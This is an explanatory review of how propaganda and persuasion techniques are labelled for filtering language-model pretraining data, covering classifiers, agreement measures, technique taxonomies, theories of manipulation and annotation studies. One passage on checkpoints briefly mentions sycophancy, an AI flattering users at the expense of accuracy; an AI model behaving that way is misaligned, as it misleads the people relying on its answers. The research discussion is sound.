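# Labelling propaganda, persuasion techniques and epistemic honesty in pretraining documents

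## What is being labelled, and how a label could change a model

Large language models learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from public web pages. These collections include encyclopedia articles and textbooks alongside advertising, partisan news, conspiracy sites and state propaganda. Since the late 2010s, natural language processing researchers have developed ways to label manipulative and unreliable writing. They mark phrases in news articles that use propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. They also mark fallacies, unsupported claims and misleading framing, and rate whole outlets for credibility.

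Much of this work aims to help readers and journalists, but developers of language models could use the same labels to choose which pretraining documents to delete, tag or rewrite. They would be hoping for a model that is more honest and manipulates people less. Propaganda here means communication designed to advance a group's agenda with a large audience, usually by emotional appeal or faulty reasoning. Manipulation means influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, though accounts of it differ. Epistemic honesty means giving evidence, stating uncertainty, representing opponents fairly and not misleading readers, even with true statements.

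### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process does not reward truth or good faith, so the model learns to predict a slogan in the same way as a careful correction of it.

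*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The project's pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so a current corpus is more than cleaned web text. A shorter stage, called mid-training, continued the same next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally go through such a stage.

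Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates examples of good responses. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers and the rankings guide further training; a simpler method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use an automatic check of whether the model completed a task.

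A filter on the pretraining corpus acts at the first stage of training, but users only meet the model after later stages, which may have strengthened, hidden or replaced the filter's effects. Because a full pretraining run is expensive, experimenters often use continued pretraining instead, which means giving an existing model further next-token training on added documents.

### How developers filter a corpus

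Billions of web pages are too many for people to read and too expensive to label with a large model. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes a corpus of medical text, calls the cost of annotating everything that way prohibitive. The usual solution is distillation, in which a large model labels a sample and a small model learns to reproduce those labels, then labels the rest. Distillation cut the medical project's labelling cost by an order of magnitude.

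The best-known open example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages documented in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The developers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model, to score 460,000 randomly sampled pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small regression model on 410,000 of the scores and kept the other 50,000 for checking. They then ran the small model over the whole 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus and kept only pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. At that threshold the small model reached an F1 of 82%, a measure of accuracy explained below. Because the reference labels also came from Llama, this F1 measures how well the small model copies the large one, not whether the large one was right.

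Later projects vary the method. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored 322 million rows of text and kept only those above the median on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, about 16% of the total. The accuracy score is a small model's estimate, not a fact-check. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) extends the same pipeline to 18 properties of each document. In principle, a developer could use this pipeline to label documents as "uses propaganda techniques" or "represents opponents fairly" instead of "educational".

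### Units and properties

A label can attach to a domain (a whole website or outlet), a document, a claim or a span, meaning a marked stretch of text that is often shorter than a sentence. Domain labels take the least work, since one rating covers every page on the site, but they are also the crudest. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, point out that propagandistic outlets periodically publish objective articles to gain credibility, and that respected outlets occasionally publish pieces that push an agenda. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) reports earlier findings that a classifier trained on articles that inherit their outlet's label may learn to recognise the source of an article instead of the propaganda in it.

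Span labels avoid this problem, but they do not determine which documents to remove. The average propaganda span in the corpus that Da San Martino and colleagues built is 47 characters long, while a filter keeps or drops whole documents. Someone must therefore decide how many marked phrases, of which kinds and in how long a text, justify removing a document.

The second choice is the property. Consider an invented paragraph from a local newspaper:

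> Crime has exploded under Mayor Lind's reckless rule. Police recorded 412 burglaries in Harlow Bay last year, up from 290 the year before. Either voters remove Lind in May, or no family in this town will sleep safely again.

Suppose both figures are correct, but the town had more than 400 burglaries in each of the previous ten years and the 290 was a single exception.

| Property | Question for the annotator | Label for this paragraph |
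|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | Does the wording work on the reader's emotions? | Loaded language ("exploded", "reckless rule"); appeal to fear (the last clause) |
| Reasoning | Do the conclusions follow? | False dilemma ("Either … or"); blame on one person for a rise that may have many causes |
| Truth | Are the checkable claims correct? | Yes, for both burglary figures |
| Misleadingness | Will readers come away with a false belief? | Yes: they will infer a new crime wave |
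| Evidence and fairness | Does the text support its claims and represent the other side? | A source for the figures, none for the blame; nothing from the mayor |

The units being labelled do not correspond one to one with these properties. A fact-checker who treats the second sentence as a claim marks it true. A span annotator marks four or five phrases. If the newspaper has a good record, a domain rating labels the whole page credible.

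Editing a text can also remove one of these properties and leave another. "Burglaries in Harlow Bay rose from 290 to 412 last year, under Mayor Lind" has no loaded language and no fallacy on its surface, but it misleads as much as the original. An annotator would need the figures for earlier years to catch this, and they are not in the text. Da San Martino and colleagues left card stacking out of their list of eighteen techniques because recognising it would likewise require a comparison with outside sources. The reverse is also common, as when a speech for a good cause is full of slogans but contains no falsehood.

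### Measuring agreement and accuracy

If two trained people cannot agree on a label, a model that learns from their labels has no stable target. The simplest measure of agreement, the share of items that both label alike, overstates how well they agree because some matches happen by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a category that covers 95% of the items. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance. Many persuasion techniques are rare, so this measure can mislead for them too.

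Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two annotators each judge whether 100 passages contain loaded language.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each answers "yes" 30% of the time. If they did so at random, both would answer "yes" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the passages and "no" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the agreement available beyond chance:

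κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Content analysts often want at least 0.8 and treat values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough only for tentative conclusions, so the earlier 80% raw agreement falls short once corrected for chance. These cut-offs are conventions, and James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that not all scholars accept them.

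Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. On the 100 passages it gives almost the same result as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and can treat a small disagreement on a rating scale (4 against 5) as less serious than a large one (1 against 5).

Kappa also assumes a fixed list of items to label. Annotators who mark spans have no such list, because each decides how many spans there are and where they begin and end. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) therefore uses gamma, an extension of alpha. Gamma finds the best alignment between two annotators' spans, then measures how much they disagree on position and label, correcting for chance. As James notes, it has no accepted scale of good and bad values, so a gamma of 0.5 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.5.

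Precision, recall and F1 measure a labeller against a reference that researchers treat as correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, recall is the share of true items that the labeller flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If annotator A is the reference, and A and B each flag 30 passages with 20 in common, B's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. For spans, researchers can give partial credit by counting overlapping characters. If the reference marks "reckless rule" and a labeller marks "Mayor Lind's reckless rule", the labeller has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

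### Four links between a label and a finished model

For labels to make a model less manipulative or more honest, four conditions must hold. The label must capture the property it is meant to capture. A classifier that takes little compute must be able to apply it to a whole corpus. Acting on the label must change the training data in the intended way, and that change must show in the trained model's behaviour. Most studies test one of these conditions and assume the others.

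Conceptual analysis and human annotation studies help assess whether a label is valid. Low agreement between annotators is a warning, although James notes that it may reflect real ambiguity in the text rather than careless work. High agreement does not guarantee validity because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two annotators from one party may agree perfectly because neither notices that party's slogans. Conceptual analysis is needed to check whether the definition separates manipulation from ordinary advocacy.

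Tests of machine annotators, comparisons of outlet ratings and audits of classifier output can show whether a label stays reliable when applied to a whole corpus. Much of the error arises because the target content is rare. If 1 page in 100 is propaganda, and a classifier catches 90% of those pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, then out of 10,000 pages it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, a precision of about 15%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a similar problem after running a safety classifier with a severity scale from 0 to 5 over a large web corpus. When it re-annotated samples of the flagged documents, 85% of those with a predicted score of 3 and 98% of those with a predicted score of 4 received lower scores. The audit did not include documents scored below 3, so the amount of harmful text the classifier missed is unknown.

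Even an accurate classifier may change the corpus in ways nobody intended. A comparison of the text before and after filtering showed that FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured pages on education, history and politics and thinned out business, entertainment and travel. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the same filter's decision on about 7% of the documents they evaluated, letting in pages it would otherwise have excluded. A propaganda filter could similarly discard a historian's article that quotes wartime posters and keep a falsehood written in sober prose. The effect also depends on whether documents are deleted, tagged or rewritten. Deleting a document removes its facts along with its rhetoric. Tagging leaves the text intact and adds a marker that the model is trained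 on with it. Rewriting keeps the topic but changes the wording, and may add errors.

Testing the last link requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train models that differ only in how their data was treated and compare their behaviour. *The FineWeb Datasets* includes such a test of educational filtering. A model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37% on a broad knowledge test after training on 350 billion tokens from filtered pages, and 33% after training on the same number from unfiltered pages. This is good evidence about knowledge in a small base model, but not about honesty in an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer, by testing whether removing text about AI systems helps a model that also trains on positive synthetic documents about AI. Filtering brought marginal gains in the base models, and the gains shrank after post-training.

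A result of that kind makes it important to know when a behaviour first appears. Researchers can find this out by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) appears only once preference training begins, removing flattering prose from the pretraining corpus would do little to reduce it.

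## Do lists of propaganda techniques separate manipulation from ordinary advocacy?

Filtering a corpus by persuasion technique makes sense only if the techniques occur mainly in manipulative text. The lists that annotators work from give limited support for this assumption, because most of their entries describe wording or arguments that campaigners for good causes use as freely as propagandists do. Whether a particular use is manipulative usually depends on facts outside the text.

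### From seven devices to 25 techniques

The lists descend from a teaching aid published in 1937 by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a group of American social scientists, educators and journalists co-founded by Clyde Miller. The institute listed seven propaganda devices: name calling, glittering generalities (attaching admired but vague words such as "freedom" to a cause), transfer (borrowing the prestige of a flag or a church), testimonial, plain folks (posing as an ordinary person), card stacking (selecting only the facts that suit) and bandwagon. It defined propaganda as any opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends, a definition that *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) quotes. This definition does not require falsehood, bad faith or harm, so it includes road-safety campaigns.

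Da San Martino and colleagues drew the eighteen techniques of their 2019 Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC) from Miller's seven, another author's list of at least 24, and Wikipedia's 69. They kept those that occur in journalism and that an annotator can recognise without outside sources.

Some later changes to the list had more to do with data than with theory. SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on a common dataset. The organisers of the 2020 task worried that systems would have too few examples of the rarest techniques, so they merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, merged bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*, and dropped intentional vagueness, leaving 14 techniques. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) extended the inventory to 23 persuasion techniques in six groups. A later task on Slavic languages,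 whose definitions appear in *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, added false equivalence and appeal to pity, bringing the total to 25.

| Group | Common feature | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the topic | Name calling; casting doubt; questioning the reputation; guilt by association; appeal to hypocrisy |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an appeal | Flag-waving; appeals to authority, to popularity, to values, and to fear or prejudice |
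| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main argument | Straw man; red herring; whataboutism; appeal to pity |
| Simplification | Makes causes, consequences or choices look simpler than they are | Causal oversimplification; false dilemma; consequential oversimplification; false equivalence |
| Call | Urges people to act or think in some way, without an argument | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time |
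| Manipulative wording | Relies on charged, vague or exaggerated words | Loaded language; obfuscation; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

Loaded language is wording with strong emotional implications, such as "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting". Name calling is the use of an emotionally loaded label for a person or group, such as "Bush the Lesser". A straw man replaces an opponent's position with a weaker one and refutes the weaker one, while a red herring introduces an irrelevant topic. Whataboutism answers a criticism with a countercharge, as when a government accused of human rights violations brings up the history of American slavery. A false dilemma presents only two options when there are more, and causal oversimplification attributes something to one cause when it has several. A conversation killer is a stock phrase, such as "it is what it is", that discourages further thought.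 An appeal to time is a claim that the moment for some action has come.

A straw man is always a defect because it misstates what the opponent said, but loaded language and repetition, which are far more common, are not defects in themselves. Loaded language, name calling and repetition account for 4,608 of the 7,485 marks in the PTC, or 62%, although the repetition count is inflated because annotators marked the original phrase as well as each repeat. Causal oversimplification, false dilemma, whataboutism, red herring and straw man account for 506 marks, or 7%. A classifier trained on this corpus therefore learns mostly to find charged words and name calling.

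The marks also don't record intent, truth or effect. Under the 25-technique definitions, an attack on someone's reputation counts whether or not the accusation is true, and an appeal to authority counts even when the authority is a real expert on the subject. Some definitions mention intent, as in "deliberately" unclear wording, but annotators can only infer it from the article. They also don't observe the article's readers, so a mark isn't evidence that the technique persuaded anyone.

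### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Intent and effect are central to most philosophical accounts of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of them into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

On the bypassing account, manipulation works without the target's rational deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. A literal reading excludes guilt trips, because the victim does think about them. If the account is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it includes dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defends a narrower version, in which manipulation is hidden influence. This version covers misdirection and gaslighting but misses a child's nagging, which is done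 openly.

On trickery accounts, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation or excessive attention to something irrelevant. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Nagging is again a problem, because it need not involve a trick. Pressure accounts easily cover it, because they define manipulation as making refusal more unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it amounts to coercion. However, most of their proponents claim only that some manipulation works this way. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce a mistake, which is either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will succeed. He sees manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, with no clear boundary between manipulative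 and other influence.

Applying any of these accounts requires knowing something about the speaker, the audience or the situation. The clearest example in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) is the political theorist Keith Dowding's proposal that an appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker really feels the emotion, and feels it for the reasons given to the audience. A politician who warns voters about immigrant crime but privately fears that immigrants will vote for the other party does not meet this standard. A colleague who is sincerely afraid of crime could meet it with the same speech, word for word, and annotators would mark the two transcripts identically. Noggle adds that dozens of people may work on a campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose beliefs should count. This is even harder to decide for an anonymous web page.

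Propaganda is no easier to identify from a text alone than manipulation. *How Propaganda Works* (Stanley, 2015) argues that propaganda, even demagoguery, can be true and sincere, and that what matters is its effect on the ideals it appeals to. Stanley uses "civic rhetoric" for propaganda that helps repair a flawed democracy and "demagoguery" for propaganda that undermines democratic ideals. By this definition, calling enslaved people "servants" was demagoguery, because the euphemism helped continue a practice its users were ashamed of. Stanley's summary of the book, *Precis of How Propaganda Works* (2016), gives the modern example of "welfare", which sounds like ordinary policy vocabulary but can convey the belief that Black Americans are lazy. An annotator looking for emotional wording would probably miss both words.

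Other philosophers disagree with Stanley about which propaganda is acceptable. Maitra (2016), in *Propaganda, Non-Rational Means, and Civic Rhetoric*, argues from campaigns against sexual assault that democracies can accept more propaganda than Stanley allows. Bonard, Contesi and Marques, in *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, argue instead that propaganda, in the predominant sense of the word, is necessarily negative, and they contest the supposedly legitimate cases. The dispute makes little difference to a corpus filter, because a technique classifier will flag civic rhetoric for its slogans, repetition and appeals to emotion whether or not it counts as propaganda.

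### A speech, a leaflet and an appeal

The technique lists take examples from Martin Luther King's 1963 "I Have a Dream" speech. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* uses it to illustrate repetition. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task* illustrates appeal to time with a passage that includes "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy". The same passage contains loaded language ("the tranquilizing drug of gradualism", "the dark and desolate valley of segregation", "the sunlit path of racial justice") and an appeal to values. Yet it is hard to call the passage manipulative on any of the accounts above, because King's purpose was open, the emotion he expressed fitted the facts of segregation, and nobody threatened the listeners. It is a natural candidate for what Stanley calls civic rhetoric.

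Whether a public-health message manipulates can depend on where and when it appears. Here is an invented leaflet:

> Polio does not wait, and neither should you. One missed dose could leave your child paralysed for life. Doctors trust this vaccine. Bring your child to the clinic on Saturday.

An annotator could mark a vaccination message for appeals to time, fear and authority. During an outbreak among unvaccinated children, the fear is reasonable and doctors' trust in the vaccine is relevant evidence. In a town where polio has not appeared for decades and the child has missed one booster, the appeal to fear exaggerates the danger, yet the wording and most of the marks are the same. Some health messages deserve their mark in any setting. The Slavic task's example of a false dilemma says of a Covid-19 vaccine, "Either one takes it or one dies", which is untrue of most people.

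Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, accept that good campaigns will carry such labels. They point out that successful polio vaccination campaigns often relied on emotional appeals, which they class as bias and, when deliberate, as propaganda. They write that the difference between bias and propaganda "lies in the intention, not in the technique", and they treat whether a benevolent campaign may use propaganda as a separate question. This position is consistent, but a developer who deleted everything with the label would in effect be deciding that even benevolent propaganda is unacceptable, without having considered the question.

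Charity appeals add the problem of truth. This one is also invented:

> Amina is six. She went to bed hungry again last night. For the price of a coffee, you can give her a week of school meals. Please give now.

An annotator would probably mark appeal to pity and appeal to time. If Amina exists and the meals cost what the charity says, pity is a fitting response to a real need. The appeal would get the same marks if a fraudster had invented her, though it would then be trickery on any account. A careful annotator might leave out the pity mark, because the definition requires pity to distract from the evidence or replace it. The taxonomy's example is a plea to acquit a defendant who has ten children, which is irrelevant to guilt, whereas a child's hunger is relevant to whether to pay for her meals. Applied this way, the definition helps annotators separate irrelevant appeals from relevant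 ones, but they still can't use it to tell the honest charity from the fraudulent one.

### Technique rates by type of outlet

Even if single marks are misleading, the techniques might be much rarer in reliable journalism. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It used an automatic classifier to count persuasion techniques in 12,427 articles from five propagandist sites created after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and in 2,371 English and French articles related to the war from established newspapers. The propagandist articles tended to contain more of the techniques, notably loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, and appeals to prejudice.

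Genre may explain part of this gap. A related classifier labelled more than three quarters of the propagandist articles as opinion, while the share of straight reporting was over six times higher in the newspapers. Faye and colleagues link the higher technique counts to the amount of opinion and satire. Comparing propagandist opinion pieces with newspaper opinion pieces would be fairer.

Some cues distinguish fake news from mainstream news much better than others. *Lumen* (2021) reports appeals to authority in 88% of mainstream news items and 92% of fake news. The similarity is unsurprising because reporters routinely quote officials and experts. The difference is clearer for indignation, which appeared in 3% of mainstream items and 13% of fake news, but a filter that relied on it would miss most of the fake news.

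Counts by trained annotators would be stronger evidence than a classifier's output, but the main corpora do not report them by outlet. Of the 451 articles in the PTC, 79 came from outlets classed as non-propagandistic, but the published technique counts combine these with the rest. Piskorski and colleagues also combine mainstream and "alternative" media in their averages, which range from 7.5 techniques per article in the Georgian test set to 38.5 in the Italian one. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) found that loaded language and doubt were common across four disinformation topics, but it excluded trustworthy articles, so it cannot show that either technique is a sign of disinformation.

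### The case for the lists

Much of this criticism judges the lists by a purpose they were not made for. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis wanted to teach people how to think, and Da San Martino and colleagues hoped that their corpus would help train readers to spot techniques. *Prta* (2020) describes a tool that highlights suspected techniques in a news article and lets the user look up what each one means. A reader who sees "appeal to fear" beside a sentence can ask who wrote it and whether the danger is real, but nobody asks these questions when a classifier deletes a page from a corpus of billions.

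A single slogan means little, but the number and mix of techniques in an article may still distinguish propaganda from other news. When Faye and colleagues added counts of each technique, along with genre and topic, to a simple text classifier, it separated propagandist from mainstream articles better than it did with the text alone. Their tests included outlets absent from the training data. So the pattern of techniques probably carries some information. But the classifier was trained to identify the type of source, so its success does not show that it could tell a manipulative editorial from an honest one.

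A measure based only on density would rate the King passage as more propagandistic than the average PTC article. That article has about 17 marks in 914 words, or 1.8 per 100 words, in a corpus drawn mostly from propagandistic outlets. The King passage has five marks in 52 words, more than five times that rate, counting only the three loaded phrases and the two occurrences of "Now is the time". The comparison is rough because the passage is short and comes from the height of a speech, but speeches, sermons and appeals naturally use these devices heavily.

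A filter could instead give more weight to flaws in argument, such as straw men and whataboutism. The King passage has neither, so it would fare better. But the whole PTC contains only 15 straw men and 48 red herrings, too few to train a reliable classifier, and even trained annotators often disagree about such labels. To test whether any combination of techniques separates manipulation from ordinary advocacy, researchers would need honest and manipulative texts of the same genre, such as appeals from real and fraudulent charities, labelled by the same annotators. None of these corpora pairs texts in that way.

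## How far trained people agree on propaganda techniques

Trained annotators who independently mark persuasion techniques in news articles agree only weakly, well below the level content analysts usually want. Most published datasets therefore add consolidation, a discussion in which the annotators and a more experienced colleague settle on final labels. The quality of the labels depends largely on which errors that discussion can correct.

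### Marking phrases in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus

Of the 451 articles in the PTC, 372 came from 13 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic. One site, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 of them. Da San Martino and colleagues thought that the eighteen techniques would take crowdworkers too long to learn, so they hired a professional annotation company.

In a trial, four annotators labelled six articles independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for the position of the spans and 0.31 when the technique also had to match. The researchers considered this low, even for such a strict measure, and added a consolidation stage. Two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator, handled about 220 articles apiece. The annotators labelled every article separately, then discussed every marked instance with the consolidator. The whole corpus took 395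 hours of work, or about 53 minutes per article.

| Comparison | Gamma, spans only | Gamma, spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotators 3 and 4, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 and the final labels | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and the final labels | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 and the final labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and the final labels | 0.42 | 0.39 |

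Agreement between annotators falls by only 0.06 when they must match on the technique as well as the span. Two people who marked the same phrase therefore usually chose the same technique for it, and annotators mostly disagreed about which phrases to mark.

To find out why annotators disagreed, Da San Martino and colleagues looked at the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had marked before the discussion. The teams kept 5,921 of them (53%), and the researchers conclude that annotators disagreed mainly because one of them had missed something. But the teams threw out the other 5,201, so marking too much was nearly as common as marking too little.

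If each single mark that survived became one of the 7,485 instances in the finished corpus, about 79% of those instances are phrases that only one of two trained readers had marked. The survival rate for single marks ranged from 70% for annotator 1 to 31% for annotator 4, who may have worked less carefully or been less persuasive in the meetings.

Loaded language and name calling dominate the corpus, so the gamma values probably reflect agreement mainly on those two techniques. They are almost no use for judging agreement on rare techniques such as straw man. Judging a whole article seems to be much easier than marking its phrases. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), three annotators reached an alpha of 0.83 when they only had to decide whether each of 200 articles was propaganda.

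### Forty annotators and six languages

The annotation campaign behind SemEval-2023 Task 3 was larger and put more effort into training annotators. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,612 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, with more than 37,000 marked spans. The English articles are the PTC articles, with labels adapted to the new list of 23 techniques.

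About 40 people took part, most of them media analysts, fact-checkers or linguists, and 80% had annotated similar texts before. They read 60 pages of guidelines, completed an online multiple-choice course and labelled practice articles. At least two of them then labelled each article independently. Every week the organisers sent each pair a report on where their labels conflicted.

Alpha before consolidation was 0.342, about half the recommended minimum of 0.667. The organisers also split the annotators into two groups by how well their labels matched the final ones. The stronger group had an alpha of 0.415 and the weaker group 0.250, so choosing better annotators improved agreement but left it well below the minimum.

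Piskorski and colleagues point out that 0.342 describes the raw labels, not the consolidated ones they released. To estimate the quality of the released labels, they give the alpha between two consolidators (whom they call curators), which was 0.588. They calculated it from articles that the two had labelled as ordinary annotators, and only in Italian, the one language with two consolidators. Two of the most experienced people therefore agreed fairly well in one language, but the reliability of the final labels in all six languages is still unknown.

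### Easy and hard techniques

*Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) breaks down the disagreement in this campaign by technique. It reports how often two annotators who marked nearly the same stretch of text gave it different labels. The table shows the four easiest techniques, the four hardest, and two that the stronger annotators found much easier than the others did.

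| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Name calling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.368 | 0.154 | 1.000 |
| False dilemma | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.000 |
| Casting doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
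| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Red herring | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Whataboutism | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

People can apparently learn to recognise a false dilemma, since the stronger annotators disagreed about it only 15% of the time. But even they disagreed at least half the time about red herring, whataboutism and repetition. For repetition, Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute this to the definition, which covers two very different things. Round values such as 0.500 and 1.000 suggest that some rates are based on only a handful of cases, so the exact order of the hard techniques means little. Still, several flaws in argument are among the labels people apply least consistently.

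This calculation makes loaded language look easier to label than it is, because it leaves out every phrase that only one annotator marked, which was the usual form of disagreement in the PTC. In absolute numbers, loaded language was also the label that annotators most often confused with others, especially name calling, because both are common and have similar definitions.

The organisers learned why annotators disagreed by meeting with them regularly. Annotators sometimes disagreed about loaded language and name calling because a word can sound stronger in one culture than in another. When labelling appeals to values or authority, some wrongly considered whether they themselves shared the value or respected the authority. Others took "simplification" literally and marked any passage that seemed too simple, although the guidelines describe specific patterns of argument. Several media analysts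 used their own knowledge of the subject, which the organisers had forbidden, or treated the task as fact-checking.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski conclude that for most techniques, disagreement came mainly from failure to follow the guidelines and less from subjective perception. They base this on the meetings and give no count of disagreements by cause. If they are right, stricter training would raise agreement, but it could also make the labels less informative about manipulation. For example, a media analyst who knows the other causes of an event can better recognise causal oversimplification than someone who looks only at the form of the sentence, but under the rules, analysts had to set such knowledge aside.

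### An expert's check on consolidated labels

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to label memes that included an expert in argumentation and persuasion, who checked whether labels were correct as well as consistent. Two companies labelled 10,000 memes with 22 techniques. Two annotators labelled each meme separately, first from its text alone and then with the picture, and then agreed on final labels with a consolidator. One meme reads "This is your child", "This is your child on vaccines" and "PERIOD". The text alone contains a conversation killer, but annotators need the picture to see the causal oversimplification.

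Each week the expert relabelled about 100 consolidated memes, counted the errors and discussed them with the annotators and consolidators. Over the campaign the expert checked 1,661 memes and found 2,001 errors of three types:

| Error in the consolidated labels | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: the expert found a technique that the team had not labelled | 1,102 | 55% |
| Incorrect: the team labelled a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 | 35% |
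| Substituted: both marked the same text but named different techniques | 193 | 10% |

Substitutions are undercounted because the researchers could identify them only in the text, not in the pictures. The pattern still resembles that of the PTC, in that trained people missed a technique more often than they misnamed it. Here, the omissions remained even after a group discussion.

Consolidation brought the labels closer to the expert's. Across the weekly sessions, the average kappa between individual annotators and the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, while the kappa between the consolidated labels and the expert ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. In sessions where the annotators agreed more with one another, their labels did not match the expert's significantly better. With only about a dozen sessions, this test could have missed a modest correlation. The result still supports the view of Bassi and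 colleagues that agreement is necessary for correctness but does not guarantee it.

Feedback seems to have reduced some errors more than others. The larger team made significantly fewer errors over the rest of the campaign than in the first week, before any feedback. Incorrect labels came in bursts, for instance when annotators misapplied conversation killer, loaded language or repetition, and fell quickly after the expert explained the definition. Missed techniques were more persistent, with annotators overlooking loaded language, name calling and smears throughout. Bassi and colleagues suggest mental overload, lapses of attention and bias as possible reasons, but did not test them.

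There was also no control group without feedback, so practice or easier memes may explain part of the improvement. Other team members checked only a sample of the expert's labels, and did so informally. The 2,001 errors are therefore disagreements with one well-qualified person, who might sometimes have been wrong.

### New agreement figures from 2025 and 2026

More recent annotation campaigns have covered tweets, memes and Indian news. The figures below are not directly comparable, because the measures, texts and tasks all differ.

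| Campaign | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* | The main technique in a tweet | Alpha 0.12 unaided, 0.59 with a model's suggestions |
| Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* | The main intent of a tweet | Alpha 0.31 |
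| Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026), in *UkrMeme* | All techniques in a meme | Alpha 0.41 |
| Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* | Phrases in Indian news articles | Overlap F1 0.63 |

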